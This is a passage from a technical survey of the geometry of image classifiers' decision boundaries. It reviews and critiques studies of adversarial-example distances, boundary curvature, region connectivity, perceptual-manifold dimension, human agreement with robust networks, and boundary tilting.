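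| ResNet-50 training | Distance | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 5 | Direction 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 46 | 34 | 17 | 12 |
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 98 | 95 | 92 | 89 |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Adversarial | 0.5 | 28 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Adversarial | 1.0 | 60 | 40 | 28 | 19 |
| Adversarial | 2.0 | 97 | 94 | 85 | 81 |

Changes to CIFAR-10 pictures are usually limited to a straight-line length of 0.5. Within that limit, an attacker on the ordinary network has at least ten perpendicular directions to choose from for each of the 100 pictures. On the adversarially trained network, the attacker has one such direction for 28 pictures and ten for only four.

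The distance grows most over the first few directions, then keeps growing slowly up to the fiftieth. It usually changes smoothly between directions too, although in some slices the boundary lies much further out between two directions than along either. For one picture, the average distance along random mixtures of all 50 directions was 0.093. Spread over the picture's 3,072 values, that is a typical change of 0.0017 per value, less than half a brightness step in an ordinary image file.

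Paiton and colleagues excluded a direction from these averages if the line left the permitted pixel range before reaching the boundary. This removed up to 60% of the random directions for the ordinary network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one. The boundary is therefore close in much of the subspace, but the averages overstate how close it is overall.

The slow growth is well supported only for CIFAR-10. MNIST fits the description less well than the paper suggests. On an ordinary MNIST network, the boundary was within distance 2 for 98% of the digits in the first direction but only 15% in the fifth. For more than 95% of the digits, the search found fewer than 30 directions. The digits may be a poor test, because many of their pixels are already fully black or white, which leaves little room to change them.

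Paiton and colleagues conclude that the training method affects the boundary much more than architecture or test accuracy does. In the two ordinarily trained networks, the boundary was at very similar distances from the images, despite the networks' different sizes. Among the adversarially trained networks, the larger one had its boundary further away, but this difference was much smaller than the difference between training methods. The study tested two designs from the same family, with one training run for each combination of design and training method, so a very different architecture could still behave differently.

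### How the boundary bends

A circle of radius $r$ has curvature $1/r$, so a tight bend has high curvature and a straight line has none. A surface can bend differently in different directions. A saddle, for instance, curves up from front to back and down from side to side.

We can measure this at a point by how an arrow perpendicular to the surface tilts when it moves a short step along the surface. The shape operator is the matrix that converts each step into the resulting tilt. For steps in certain directions, all at right angles to one another, the arrow tilts exactly along the line of the step. These directions are the eigenvectors of the matrix, and their eigenvalues, called the principal curvatures, give the tilt per unit of step. The boundary of a CIFAR-10 network has 3,071 principal curvatures at every point.

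For a direction $v$ of length 1 along the boundary, the curvature is

$$\kappa(v) = \frac{v^\top H v}{\|\nabla F\|_2},$$

where $F$ is the difference between two class scores and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives. Ordinary ReLU networks consist of flat pieces and lack usable second derivatives, so Paiton and colleagues trained their networks with a smooth activation function.

They measured curvature in ten adversarial directions for each of 50 pictures. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, both between pairs of test pictures and between a picture and its adversarial examples. In each network, the boundary was more curved between a picture and its adversarial examples than between test pictures. Curvature was also much larger in the directions the search found than in random ones, and the effect of adversarial training was clearer in the directions the search found.

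They also argue that earlier curvature formulas were wrong. On a sphere of radius $r$, every principal curvature should equal $1/r$, up to sign. For a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, where the correct value is 1, a formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis was off by 150 on average. As printed, that formula omits the step of scaling the gradient to length 1. The formula in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) includes this step and was off by 0.1.

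The criticism of Poole and colleagues' formula looks unfair. In all nine sphere tests, its average error is exactly the true curvature divided by the number of dimensions. The formula would produce this error if it got every curvature right and added one extra zero, for the direction perpendicular to the surface. One extra zero among 3,072 values is harmless. The older measurements may therefore be sound if the code behind them scaled the gradient, and Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that those measurements may have been correct.

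### The sign of the curvature

Two 2017 papers by nearly the same team seem to disagree about which way the boundary curves near natural images. Fawzi and colleagues report a bias towards negative curvature, while *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, reports strongly positive curvature.

A two-dimensional example shows what the sign of the curvature means. Suppose the nearest boundary point is at distance 1 from the picture, and an attacker moves at 45° to the direction of that point. If the boundary is straight, the attacker reaches it after travelling 1.41. If it curves around the picture with a radius of 2, which is a curvature of +0.5, the attacker reaches it after 1.16. If it bulges towards the picture with the same radius, a curvature of −0.5, the attacker never reaches it. Positive curvature therefore lets an attacker reach the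 boundary in more directions.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different directions. Fawzi and colleagues examined all the principal curvatures at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Most were close to zero and the rest skewed negative, so the average was negative. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues identified the few directions in which the boundary is most positively curved across many pictures. The average curvature over 3,071 directions can be negative even when the curvature in a few of them is strongly positive. Paiton and colleagues found both positive and negative curvature at every boundary point they examined, and the average for their ordinary network tended to be negative.

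The text of Fawzi and colleagues' paper says that natural images have negative average curvature, but a table lists the average as positive for 97% of them on one network. The sign depends on which class score is subtracted from the other. Their detection algorithm subtracts the predicted class's score from the rival's, which agrees with the text. The table either uses the opposite order or contains a mistake.

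Many pictures share the positively curved directions, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used this to explain universal perturbations, single changes that fool a network on most pictures. They found the shared directions from 100 training pictures and drew random changes from the small subspace that these directions span. These changes fooled the network on nearly 85% of unseen pictures, though they were a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool it on most pictures. An earlier algorithm needed at least 2,000 pictures to reach a similar success rate. The subspace also overlapped with that of a second network, which may be why universal perturbations transfer between networks.

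Fawzi and colleagues found a similar link for ordinary adversarial examples. Adversarial perturbations had 64% of their length in a subspace of 200 shared curved directions, compared with 25% for random noise. This shows that the curved directions are also the sensitive ones, but not that curvature causes the sensitivity. A perturbation tailored to one picture only requires the boundary to be close, and a flat boundary can be as close as a curved one.

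### Noise on either side of the boundary

In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2024) studied the surroundings of a picture by adding Gaussian noise to many copies of it and counting how many keep the label, rather than by searching for the nearest boundary point. The persistence of a picture is the highest noise level σ up to which at least 70% of the copies keep the label. For a flat boundary at distance $d$, the persistence is about $1.9d$, whichever side the picture is on.

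On ImageNet, natural goldfinch photographs had an average persistence of 0.0146 in VGG16, and adversarial versions had 0.0011. In AlexNet the figures were 0.0155 and 0.0049. These gaps are weaker evidence about the boundary's shape than they seem, because attacks usually stop soon after crossing the boundary, so an adversarial image would have low persistence even if the boundary were flat. The result also reversed in the simplest MNIST networks, where the attack had to change the digits so much that the adversarial versions were more stable than the originals.

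A better test is to measure persistence along the straight line from a goldfinch photograph to its adversarial version. Bell and colleagues found that persistence dropped sharply where the label changed, whereas with a flat boundary it would shrink gradually to zero and then grow at the same rate on the other side. This suggests that the goldfinch class fills most of the space around the crossing point and that the wrong class occupies a narrower wedge. Such a boundary bulges inwards when seen from the original photograph, which agrees with the negative average curvature. However, the plot shows only one such path.

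They also measured the angle at which straight lines cross the boundary. Lines between two test pictures tended to cross it obliquely, while lines to adversarial examples were closer to perpendicular. They conjecture that oblique boundaries and negative curvature together make networks vulnerable.

### The boundary during training

Daniely and Mehalel's theorem shows that the boundary of a network with random weights lies close to every input. Mickisch and colleagues measured how training changes the distance between inputs and the boundary. They ran the DeepFool attack after each pass through the training data, on networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

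Before training, the boundary was very close to the images, in line with the theorem. After one pass through the training data, it was much farther away. It then moved closer again, and the distance never returned to its early peak. The boundary was still approaching the images late in training, when the networks already made few errors. Adversarial training kept the average distance fairly high throughout and greatly reduced the drift back toward the images.

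Mickisch and colleagues give evidence against the two obvious explanations for why the boundary moves closer to images during training, which are that the network is too small and that it overfits. The same architectures kept the boundary further away under adversarial training, so they had enough capacity to do so. The boundary also moved closer while test error was still falling, whereas overfitting should raise it, and test images were no closer to the boundary than training images. Misclassified images were closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and the distance to the boundary shrank further as training went on.

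DeepFool gives only an upper bound on the distance, so part of the apparent drift could come from the attack working better on networks that have trained for longer. But the result at the end of training agrees with later measurements on CIFAR-10, which used a different search. Longer ordinary training can evidently improve a network's accuracy while making it easier to fool.

### Classes near a picture

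Paiton and colleagues also recorded which wrong labels appeared in the 50 directions around each picture. They measured the variety of these labels by entropy, which is zero if every error has the same label and rises as the errors spread more evenly over the classes.

| Correct class | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, adversarial | WideResNet, ordinary | WideResNet, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
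| Airplane | 1.70 | 1.81 | 1.83 | 1.84 |
| Car | 1.01 | 1.26 | 1.47 | 1.44 |
| Bird | 1.72 | 1.59 | 1.69 | 1.63 |
| Cat | 1.56 | 1.97 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| Deer | 1.41 | 1.98 | 1.55 | 1.80 |
| Dog | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| Frog | 1.12 | 1.51 | 1.23 | 1.38 |
| Horse | 1.63 | 1.78 | 1.65 | 1.95 |
| Ship | 1.74 | 1.39 | 1.78 | 1.77 |
| Truck | 1.79 | 1.88 | 1.68 | 1.79 |

Adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes in the smaller network and six in the larger one. The average rose from 1.52 to 1.70 in the smaller network but only from 1.59 to 1.66 in the larger. The entropy for cats rose in one network and fell in the other. These results are tentative because there were only ten pictures per class. Paiton and colleagues interpret them as a sign that the classes nearest to a picture are less related to its meaning after adversarial training.

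Adversarial training did seem to make individual perturbations more meaningful, though. To make the trained network classify a ship as a car, the search added shapes that look like wheels. One ship altered by a perturbation of length 1.12 could pass for a car at first glance, but a horse altered by one of length 1.20 was still plainly a horse. The changes became noticeable on this network from about the twentieth direction, so some of the later ones may really change what the image shows. On the ordinary network, they stayed hard to see even past the fiftieth.

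### Surviving conjectures and unmeasured directions

On CIFAR-10, the distance to the nearest error mostly changes smoothly from one direction to the next. This is strong evidence against tiny, isolated pockets of error, which should make the distance change abruptly. Paiton and colleagues draw the same conclusion about a later proposal that sharp protrusions of the boundary cause adversarial examples.

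Szegedy and colleagues were still right that random noise rarely finds these errors. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, random noise has only about 13% of its length in any given 50-dimensional subspace, so it must be about eight times as long as a targeted change to go equally far within that subspace. A region of errors can therefore be broad in 50 directions and still be very hard to reach with random noise. This also reconciles the broad regions with the narrow wedge that Bell and colleagues describe.

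The evidence supports Goodfellow and colleagues' prediction of broad regions better than it supports the strict form of their linear explanation. In a purely linear classifier with ten classes, only nine independent directions affect which score is highest, so a perfect search would find no more than nine. The search found 50 for every CIFAR-10 picture, which suggests that the boundary bends. This is not conclusive, because an imperfect search leaves part of each short direction unused and can later count that part as a new direction.

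The search also covered only fifty directions, under 2% of the total, and the distances it measured are upper bounds. A better search might find the boundary closer, which would strengthen the main finding but could change the rate at which distance grows. Nobody has repeated the search on full-size photographs. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) instead restricts the attacker to a subspace, such as a random set of pixels, and measures how success depends on the subspace's dimension.

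It also remains unclear whether a flatter boundary makes a network more robust. Adversarial training both flattens the boundary and moves it further from the images, so comparing finished networks cannot separate the two effects, although researchers have tried penalising curvature directly during training. Measuring the distance to the boundary also does not show what lies beyond it. If a network misclassifies images near a picture of a dog as cats, those images might belong to the same connected region as photographs of cats, or to a separate region with the same label.

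## The shape, size and content of whole decision regions

When an attack alters a picture of a dog so that a network labels it "cat", the altered picture seems to lie in the same connected region as ordinary photographs of cats. In the networks tested so far, a path joins the altered picture to those photographs, and the network labels every picture along it "cat". Each class seems to have one large region that passes close to almost every picture, including pictures of other things. Researchers know less about these whole regions than about the boundary near individual pictures, and most of the evidence dates from 2026.

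### Paths between pictures

A region is connected if a continuous path inside it joins any two of its points. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, tested whether decision regions are connected by trying to build such paths. Their algorithm starts with the straight line between two pictures that share a label, along which one picture gradually blends into the other. If part of the line has a different label, the algorithm makes the smallest change it can find to the midpoint that restores the label. It then treats each half of the path the same way, until every point it samples has the right label. The samples are about a ten-thousandth of the total distance apart.

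The experiment used CaffeNet, an ImageNet network, and tested 1,000 pairs of images of each of three kinds. The first kind paired two ordinary pictures with the same label. The second paired an ordinary picture with an adversarial example that the network gave the same label, and the third paired an ordinary picture with random noise that an attack had pushed into the same class. In all three cases, the results suggested that a path within the class's region connects the two images, and other architectures gave similar results. The boundary could still cross the path between two sampled points, so this is not a proof.

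The paths were almost straight, on average 0.01% longer than the direct line. A path with a single bend at its midpoint would be this much longer if the bend were off the line by 0.7% of the distance between the pictures. But the regions are not convex, so a straight line between two pictures in the same region can leave it. A random blend of two pictures from the same region stayed in it about 80% of the time, and blends of more pictures stayed much less often.

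Such short detours probably reflect the same weakness that attackers exploit. If a blend of two puma pictures gets another label, a tiny change is enough to get it labelled a puma again, just as a tiny change can get a picture of something else labelled a puma. A region can therefore be in one piece and still have its boundary close to the data. Similarly, two combs with their teeth pushed together are each in one piece, but every point on a tooth is close to the other comb.

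### Loops and holes

A connected region can still have holes. It is called simply connected if every loop of string inside it can shrink to a point without leaving the region. A disc is simply connected, but a ring is not, because a loop around the hole gets caught. In three dimensions, a loop can slide around a bubble-shaped hole and still shrink, but it gets caught if it circles a rod-shaped hole that runs right through the region. A shrinking loop sweeps out a sheet, so another way to test whether a region is simply connected is to check that every loop is the edge of such a sheet inside the region.

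Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, searched for these sheets. They joined four pictures with the same label into a loop, using the path method of Fawzi and colleagues, and made a first sheet across it by blending the four corners. They then checked a grid of test points on the sheet. If any point in a patch had the wrong label, they divided the patch into four and moved any mislabelled new corner back into the region, repeating this up to 14 times. A patch passed if every grid point had the right label, or if its four corners did and it had shrunk to half a grey level per pixel (one grey level is one of the 255 brightness steps).

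They tried one loop for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes on six networks, and filled all 6,000. The effort varied a great deal:

| Network | Loops filled by the first sheet | Mean number of patches |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 6.5% | 24,248 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 8.4% | 21,188 |
| ResNet-50 | 15.9% | 15,644 |
| ViT-B/16 | 27.9% | 6,799 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 38.6% | 5,198 |
| Swin-T | 41.5% | 4,462 |

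The three newer designs, at the bottom of the table, needed far fewer patches. The number of patches does not measure how complicated each network's regions are, because for about one class in five, joining the same four pictures in a different order changed whether the first sheet was enough.

To check that their procedure could fail, Swaminathan and Akgün built an artificial region with a known hole and ran the procedure on a loop around it. When the hole's radius was half a grey level or more, the procedure reached its limit of 14 divisions without filling the loop, as it should. When the radius was a quarter of a grey level or less, the procedure missed the hole and wrongly accepted the loop.

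A change of half a grey level in every colour value of a 224 by 224 pixel picture, with three values per pixel, amounts to a straight-line distance of 0.76. The panda that Ford and colleagues attacked had an error at 0.024, about thirty times closer. If the threshold from the artificial region carries over to real networks, the test cannot detect holes of the size that matters most for adversarial examples. The sheets can also pass through arrays of numbers outside the valid pixel range, which no attacker could submit as a picture.

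Training seems to make the loops easier to fill. On CIFAR-100, Swaminathan and Akgün filled all 2,000 loops in two trained copies of a small network, but only 877 of 1,520 in two untrained copies. For the other 643, the procedure reached the limit without finding a sheet, though one may exist. The comparison is also inexact because they changed the untrained networks' regions by subtracting each class's average score. Without this step, an untrained network gives almost every picture the same label.

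Connected regions could conceivably be part of the problem. Quynh Nguyen and colleagues argued in 2018 that networks with too little expressive power must learn connected regions, and that this makes adversarial examples inevitable. But the path and loop studies tested only ordinary networks, so we can't tell from them whether adversarial training changes the topology of the regions (how they connect and where they have holes), or whether such a change would help.

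### The area of the boundary

Two decision regions can each be in one piece whether the boundary between them is smooth or heavily folded. Burfitt and colleagues measured this folding by estimating the boundary's area. Their method uses the fact that the volume of a thin layer around a surface is roughly the surface's area times the layer's thickness.

A circle of radius 0.3 inside a square of side 1 shows how this works. The points within 0.01 of the circle form a ring with an area of 0.0377, so about 3.8% of random points in the square fall in it. Dividing 0.0377 by the ring's thickness of 0.02 gives 1.885, which is the circle's circumference. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the number of random points, not the number of dimensions, so the method does not need the impossible grids described earlier.

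Burfitt and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with different amounts of dropout, ten times for each setting. For each network, they drew 100,000 random points, attacked each with a very small fast gradient sign step, and counted how many changed label. They sampled mainly from small cubes around the training images and around boundary points that lie between two training images of different classes.

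In convolutional networks, the boundary near the training pictures was smallest at or just below the amount of dropout that gave the best test accuracy. The boundary between the classes generally grew with more dropout. In fully connected networks, the pattern differed for each dataset and training method. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, their accuracy peaked where the boundary between the classes was largest. Burfitt and colleagues conclude that accuracy in convolutional networks is inversely proportional to the amount of boundary. This is too strong, because the best accuracy and the smallest boundary sometimes occurred at slightly different amounts of dropout.

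These experiments compared boundary area with clean accuracy and did not test robustness. A one-step attack can also fail near a boundary, so the estimates are lower bounds. Burfitt and colleagues found that in networks trained for a long time, many gradients far from the boundary had vanished, as in the one-pixel example. The same masking that misled the designers of defences can therefore affect attack-based maps of the regions.

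### Perceptual manifolds

The most ambitious attempt to measure the regions themselves is *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, by Alessandro Salvatore, Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as the set of all pictures that the network assigns to that class with high confidence:

$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\},$$

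where $D$ is the number of pixel values and $p(c \mid x)$ is the network's probability for the class. To sample from this set, they start with a picture of random noise and change it step by step in the direction that raises the probability of the class. They keep every pixel value between 0 and 1, and stop as soon as the probability exceeds 0.9. They collected up to a million samples this way and estimated how many dimensions the samples occupy.

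One of their two estimates, the participation ratio, measures how evenly the samples vary in different directions. If the variances along perpendicular directions are $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$, the ratio is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

Two directions with equal variance give a ratio of 2. If one variance is 9 and the other is 1, the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation is in one direction.

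The other estimate uses the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a set with $d$ dimensions, the ratio of the second distance to the first is less than μ with probability $1 - \mu^{-d}$. Half the samples therefore have a ratio below 1.035 if $d$ is 20 and below 1.0014 if $d$ is 500. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension, so for large regions this method gives only a lower bound.

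| Pictures | Pixel values | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Samples from an undefended CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Samples from the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 150 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | 150,528 | about 20 | not measured |
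| Samples from an undefended ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | not measured |

Because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues infer that networks confidently classify exponentially more pictures as cats than people do. They call this exponential misalignment. They explain adversarial examples by proposing that a network's "cat" set fills so much of the space that every picture is close to it. If that is right, robustness requires regions with far fewer dimensions.

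They tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional sets, although no one had trained them to lower the dimension. The search had to travel further from random noise to reach lower-dimensional sets, with squared distances ranging from near zero to about 600. A smaller group of ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

Samples from most networks looked like noise, even to a person who knew which class to expect. A few samples from the most robust networks were recognisable, and these came from the sets with the lowest dimension. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the recognisable horse, dog and deer came from sets with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. But even in the most robust networks, the main directions of variation matched those of real photographs hardly better than chance.

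### Checking the distance formula

To explain why high dimension should bring a region close to every picture, Salvatore and colleagues use a toy model. They replace the region with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that has $d$ dimensions inside a space of $D$ dimensions. For a random picture, they derive the expected squared distance to the ellipsoid:

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2,$$

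where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term is the distance in the directions that the ellipsoid lacks, and the second is any remaining distance in the directions it has.

The paper draws the radii evenly from the range 6 to 30, which makes $R$ about 19.3. For an ellipsoid with 20 dimensions in the CIFAR-10 space, the first term is 3,052/6 = 509 and the second is zero, which agrees with the paper's figure of about 500. For an ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions, the first term is zero and the second is (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11, whereas the paper gives about 50.

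The discrepancy arises because the formula treats the ellipsoid as a ball with radius $R$. A stretched ellipsoid leaves more distance to cover in the directions where it is narrow. Solving for the nearest point on the real ellipsoid gives about 52, so the quoted distance is right for the toy model and the formula underestimates it.

A larger problem with the toy model is that it does not explain attacks as small as the real ones. A change of 8/255 to every pixel value has a squared length of about 3, while even the ellipsoid of maximum dimension is at a squared distance of about 50. For an undefended network, the distance to the region is close to zero. Since the ellipsoid's dimension cannot be any higher, something else must account for the remaining difference.

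According to the formula, a ball with all 3,072 dimensions but a radius of 1 lies at a squared distance of about 468, nearly as far away as the 20-dimensional ellipsoid. This suggests that a region with many dimensions is close to everything only if it is also large or winds through the whole space. Having many dimensions does not make a class's region large. No picture can have more than 90% probability for two classes at once, so the ten CIFAR-10 regions do not overlap, and at least one of them takes up no more than a tenth of the space.

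### Whether dimension causes vulnerability

Salvatore and colleagues present high dimension as the fundamental reason for adversarial examples. Their evidence from real networks is a correlation, and none of their experiments changes a region's dimension while holding other things fixed. There is also reason to think their method would produce much of this correlation by itself.

In the literal sense of dimension, every perceptual manifold has all 3,072 dimensions, in both robust and undefended networks, because a small ball of other confidently classified pictures surrounds each picture in it. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly the samples spread across them, which depends on how the search finds the samples.

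The search starts from noise, which already varies in every direction. A million images of pure noise, with no network involved, would score about 3,063 on CIFAR-10, and the undefended network's samples scored about 3,060. On ImageNet, pure noise would score about 131,000, and the undefended network's samples scored just over 130,000. The search evidently had to move the noise so little that the estimate mostly describes the starting points.

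This also ties the estimated dimension to the distance travelled. Suppose the search shifts each noise picture by a random combination of the same ten directions. The participation ratio then depends on how far it goes:

| Squared length of the shift | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,072 |
| 1 | 3,058 |
| 10 | 2,144 |
| 100 | 122 |

Only the length of the shift differs between the rows, so a network whose regions are further from noise would tend to show a lower dimension, whatever the shape of those regions. A network whose regions are far away is also robust almost by definition. Salvatore and colleagues checked that distances from noise track distances from real pictures, at least for the "truck" class. This makes distance sensible to measure, but it does not separate the effect of dimension from that of distance.

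The confidence threshold also affects the networks differently. Undefended networks are often more than 95% confident in real pictures that they classify correctly, so a 90% threshold includes most of those pictures. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident, so the same threshold excludes most real pictures and keeps only especially typical-looking ones. The search has to go further to reach these, and for two of the robust networks, including the 2024 leader, it failed for one of the ten classes.

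The comparison with people is also imperfect, because photographs of cats are only some of the pictures that people would call a cat. People also accept drawings, odd colours and cats covered in noise. Noise, at least, has little effect on the participation ratio. If pixel values within a class have a standard deviation of about 0.25, adding clearly visible noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the ratio only from 10 to about 13. People would still not accept pure static as a cat, whereas ordinary networks do so with great confidence after the static is changed slightly. So the gap between networks and people is real, although it has been measured less well than the figures of 3,060 and 10 suggest.

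The estimated dimension may have little to do with what a class means. In CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a written description, the sets for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" had participation ratios above 135,000, and the ratio for a string of random letters was about the same.

Robustness also doesn't closely track dimension. One network on the leaderboard has 43% robust accuracy, yet the participation ratios of its ten classes range from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. Adversarial training can thus bring a network to more than half the current record for robust accuracy while some of its regions still have participation ratios nearly as high as that of noise. Higher robustness may still turn out to require low-dimensional regions, but for now low dimension looks more like a by-product of pushing the boundary away than the cause of robustness.

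### Where people and robust networks disagree

A region could have a suitable size and shape and still contain the wrong pictures. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compared the regions of robust ImageNet networks with human judgement on 1,008 pictures made to expose disagreements.

Reznik and colleagues took four adversarially trained networks, paired them in all six possible ways, and assigned a different class to each network in a pair. A search then adjusted the inputs of BigGAN, a network that generates pictures, until one network classified the picture as, say, a lion and the other as a race car. The search used the networks' outputs and not their gradients, so gradient masking could not interfere. BigGAN kept the pictures fairly natural, and all of them contained object-like forms. The eight classes gave 56 ordered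 pairs. For each combination of networks and classes, the researchers kept the three pictures on which both networks were most confident of their conflicting answers.

Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten people judging each picture. On pictures made so that two networks would choose different classes, each network matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority vote of the other nine people matched each person's choice between 85.0% and 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed, the networks matched their choice close to 50% of the time.

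The figures near 50% look worse for the networks than they are. The two networks in a pair always give opposite answers, so exactly one of them agrees with each person, and the average over the four networks has to be about 50% however good they are. But the selection did not force each network's figure to be near 50%. When Reznik and colleagues simulated one network matching a typical person's judgements, it agreed with people between 85.5% and 87.9% of the time. So none of the four is close to human judgement, but the figures near 50% are a poor measure of how far away they are.

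A fairer test used 17 other robust networks from RobustBench that had not been used to make or choose the pictures. On average, they agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. This 14-point gap is much smaller than the one in the headline result, but much harder to dismiss. The gap is probably even smaller on ordinary photographs, because Reznik and colleagues kept only pictures that confused some robust network.

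Among the 17 networks, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often. The study included no undefended networks, so it cannot show whether adversarial training brings a network's regions closer to human categories. An earlier study by Tal Golan and colleagues suggests that it does, at least on small pictures. They made pictures that a robust network and an ordinary one classified differently, and people tended to agree with the robust network.

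This mismatch is consistent with the networks' robust accuracy. Adversarial training covers only small balls around the training pictures, and BigGAN's pictures can lie far outside them, where the training objective does not specify a picture's class. Reznik and colleagues suggest classifiers that model what the pictures in each class look like, since such models would provide some guidance in the space between the training pictures.

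### Changes that should alter the label

Robust training can also cause errors within the permitted distance. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small changes that alter what a person sees but leave the network's label the same. A network that ignores such changes is excessively invariant. This kind of attack relies on the network's boundary being in the wrong place, so the picture does not have to cross it.

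They worked with MNIST, the only image dataset on which networks withstood large perturbations at the time. Their automated attack takes a digit, such as an 8, and finds the closest training picture of a different digit, after allowing for small rotations and shifts. It then makes the 8 as similar to that picture as the limit permits. They also altered some digits by hand. They counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the people who labelled the result agreed on a new digit.

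| Largest change per pixel | Method | Share of digits whose label changed for people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Automated | 21% |
| 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Automated | 37% |
| 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

One of the tested networks was mathematically proven to keep its correct label on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the automated examples at that limit, this network agreed with people 60% of the time. On the handmade ones, it agreed only 12% of the time, which matches the share of digits that people still read as before. The proof was sound, but it guaranteed this failure, because a network whose label stays fixed within the limit will be wrong whenever a change that small makes people read a different digit.

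Networks that were more robust to ordinary attacks disagreed with people more often on these digits. Even robustness to changes below 0.1 per pixel made networks more vulnerable to this attack than undefended networks. A standard test of robust accuracy would count all these errors as successes, because it still treats the original label as correct.

No single radius fits a picture in every direction. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, using a change with a straight-line length of 19. Random noise of the same length leaves the goldfinch easy to see. A network that is robust to every change of length 19 must classify the pineapple as a goldfinch. If the radius is small enough to exclude the pineapple, the network can meet the robustness requirement and still misclassify the noisy goldfinch.

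On natural pictures, this conflict is minor because current limits on the size of changes are small. The human study of the best CIFAR-10 network found changed labels in only about 7% of test pictures. The conflict would grow if researchers learned to defend against much larger changes. Anyone who trains for robustness at a fixed radius is aiming for a region made of equal balls around the training pictures, but the region that people have in mind is long in some directions and very thin in others.

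A better measure of distance would solve this, but finding one is as hard as the original problem. Tramèr and colleagues call a measure aligned with human judgement if every picture is closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class. With such a measure, a nearest-neighbour classifier would need only one labelled example per class to classify every picture correctly. So a designer cannot write down the right region and then train a network to fit it, and most of the information about where the region should end has to come from the training data.

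## Controlled experiments on why boundaries lie close to data

An ordinary network's boundary passes close to almost every picture, but measuring that distance does not explain why training leaves the boundary there. To find a cause, researchers have to change one factor, such as the training data or the width of a layer, and check whether robustness changes. Such experiments have produced adversarial examples in at least three ways: by making a classifier fit noise, by giving it useful patterns that are easy to alter, and by forcing it to store features in too few dimensions. It is much less clear how much each contributes in a real image classifier.

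### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin pointed out that a boundary can separate two classes well and still run very close to both. For example, points in a plane might spread widely from left to right, with a standard deviation of 1, and hardly at all up and down, with a standard deviation of 0.001. The class depends only on whether a point is left or right of the centre. A vertical boundary through the centre classifies every point correctly, and a typical point is about 1 away from it.

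Tilting the boundary by 81° makes it nearly horizontal. The points lie so close to the horizontal axis that almost all of them stay on the correct side. But a point that was 1 away from the boundary is now only cos 81° ≈ 0.16 away, and the shortest way across is almost straight up or down, a direction unrelated to the class. By Tanay and Griffin's formula, increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° reduces the distance to the boundary by a factor of more than six but changes the labels of just 0.2% of the points. Accuracy on a test set drawn from the same points would therefore barely change.

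They attributed the tilt to overfitting. They made artificial pictures whose left half was noise and whose right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to use only the right half, so changing its answer required a change that a person would see. They then replaced 5% of the pictures with pure noise. With a penalty on large weights (a form of regularisation), the classifier's weights turned by only 3% of a right angle from the line joining the average pictures of the two classes. Without the penalty, the classifier fitted every noisy picture, its weights turned by 97% of a right angle, and barely visible changes could fool it. Weakening the penalty on a classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s had a similar effect.

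If deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, better regularisation should make them both more robust and more accurate. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) conjecture in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* that adversarial training works by removing this tilt. But Mickisch and colleagues found that a deep network's boundary moves towards the pictures while test error is still falling, which is not what we would expect if the cause were overfitting.

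Tanay and Griffin also found that the penalty fails when applied in the wrong space. When they rescaled the digits so that every direction had equal variance, the penalised classifier had a test error of only 1.5%, but a change of length around $10^{-18}$ could flip its labels.

### Useful patterns that are easy to alter

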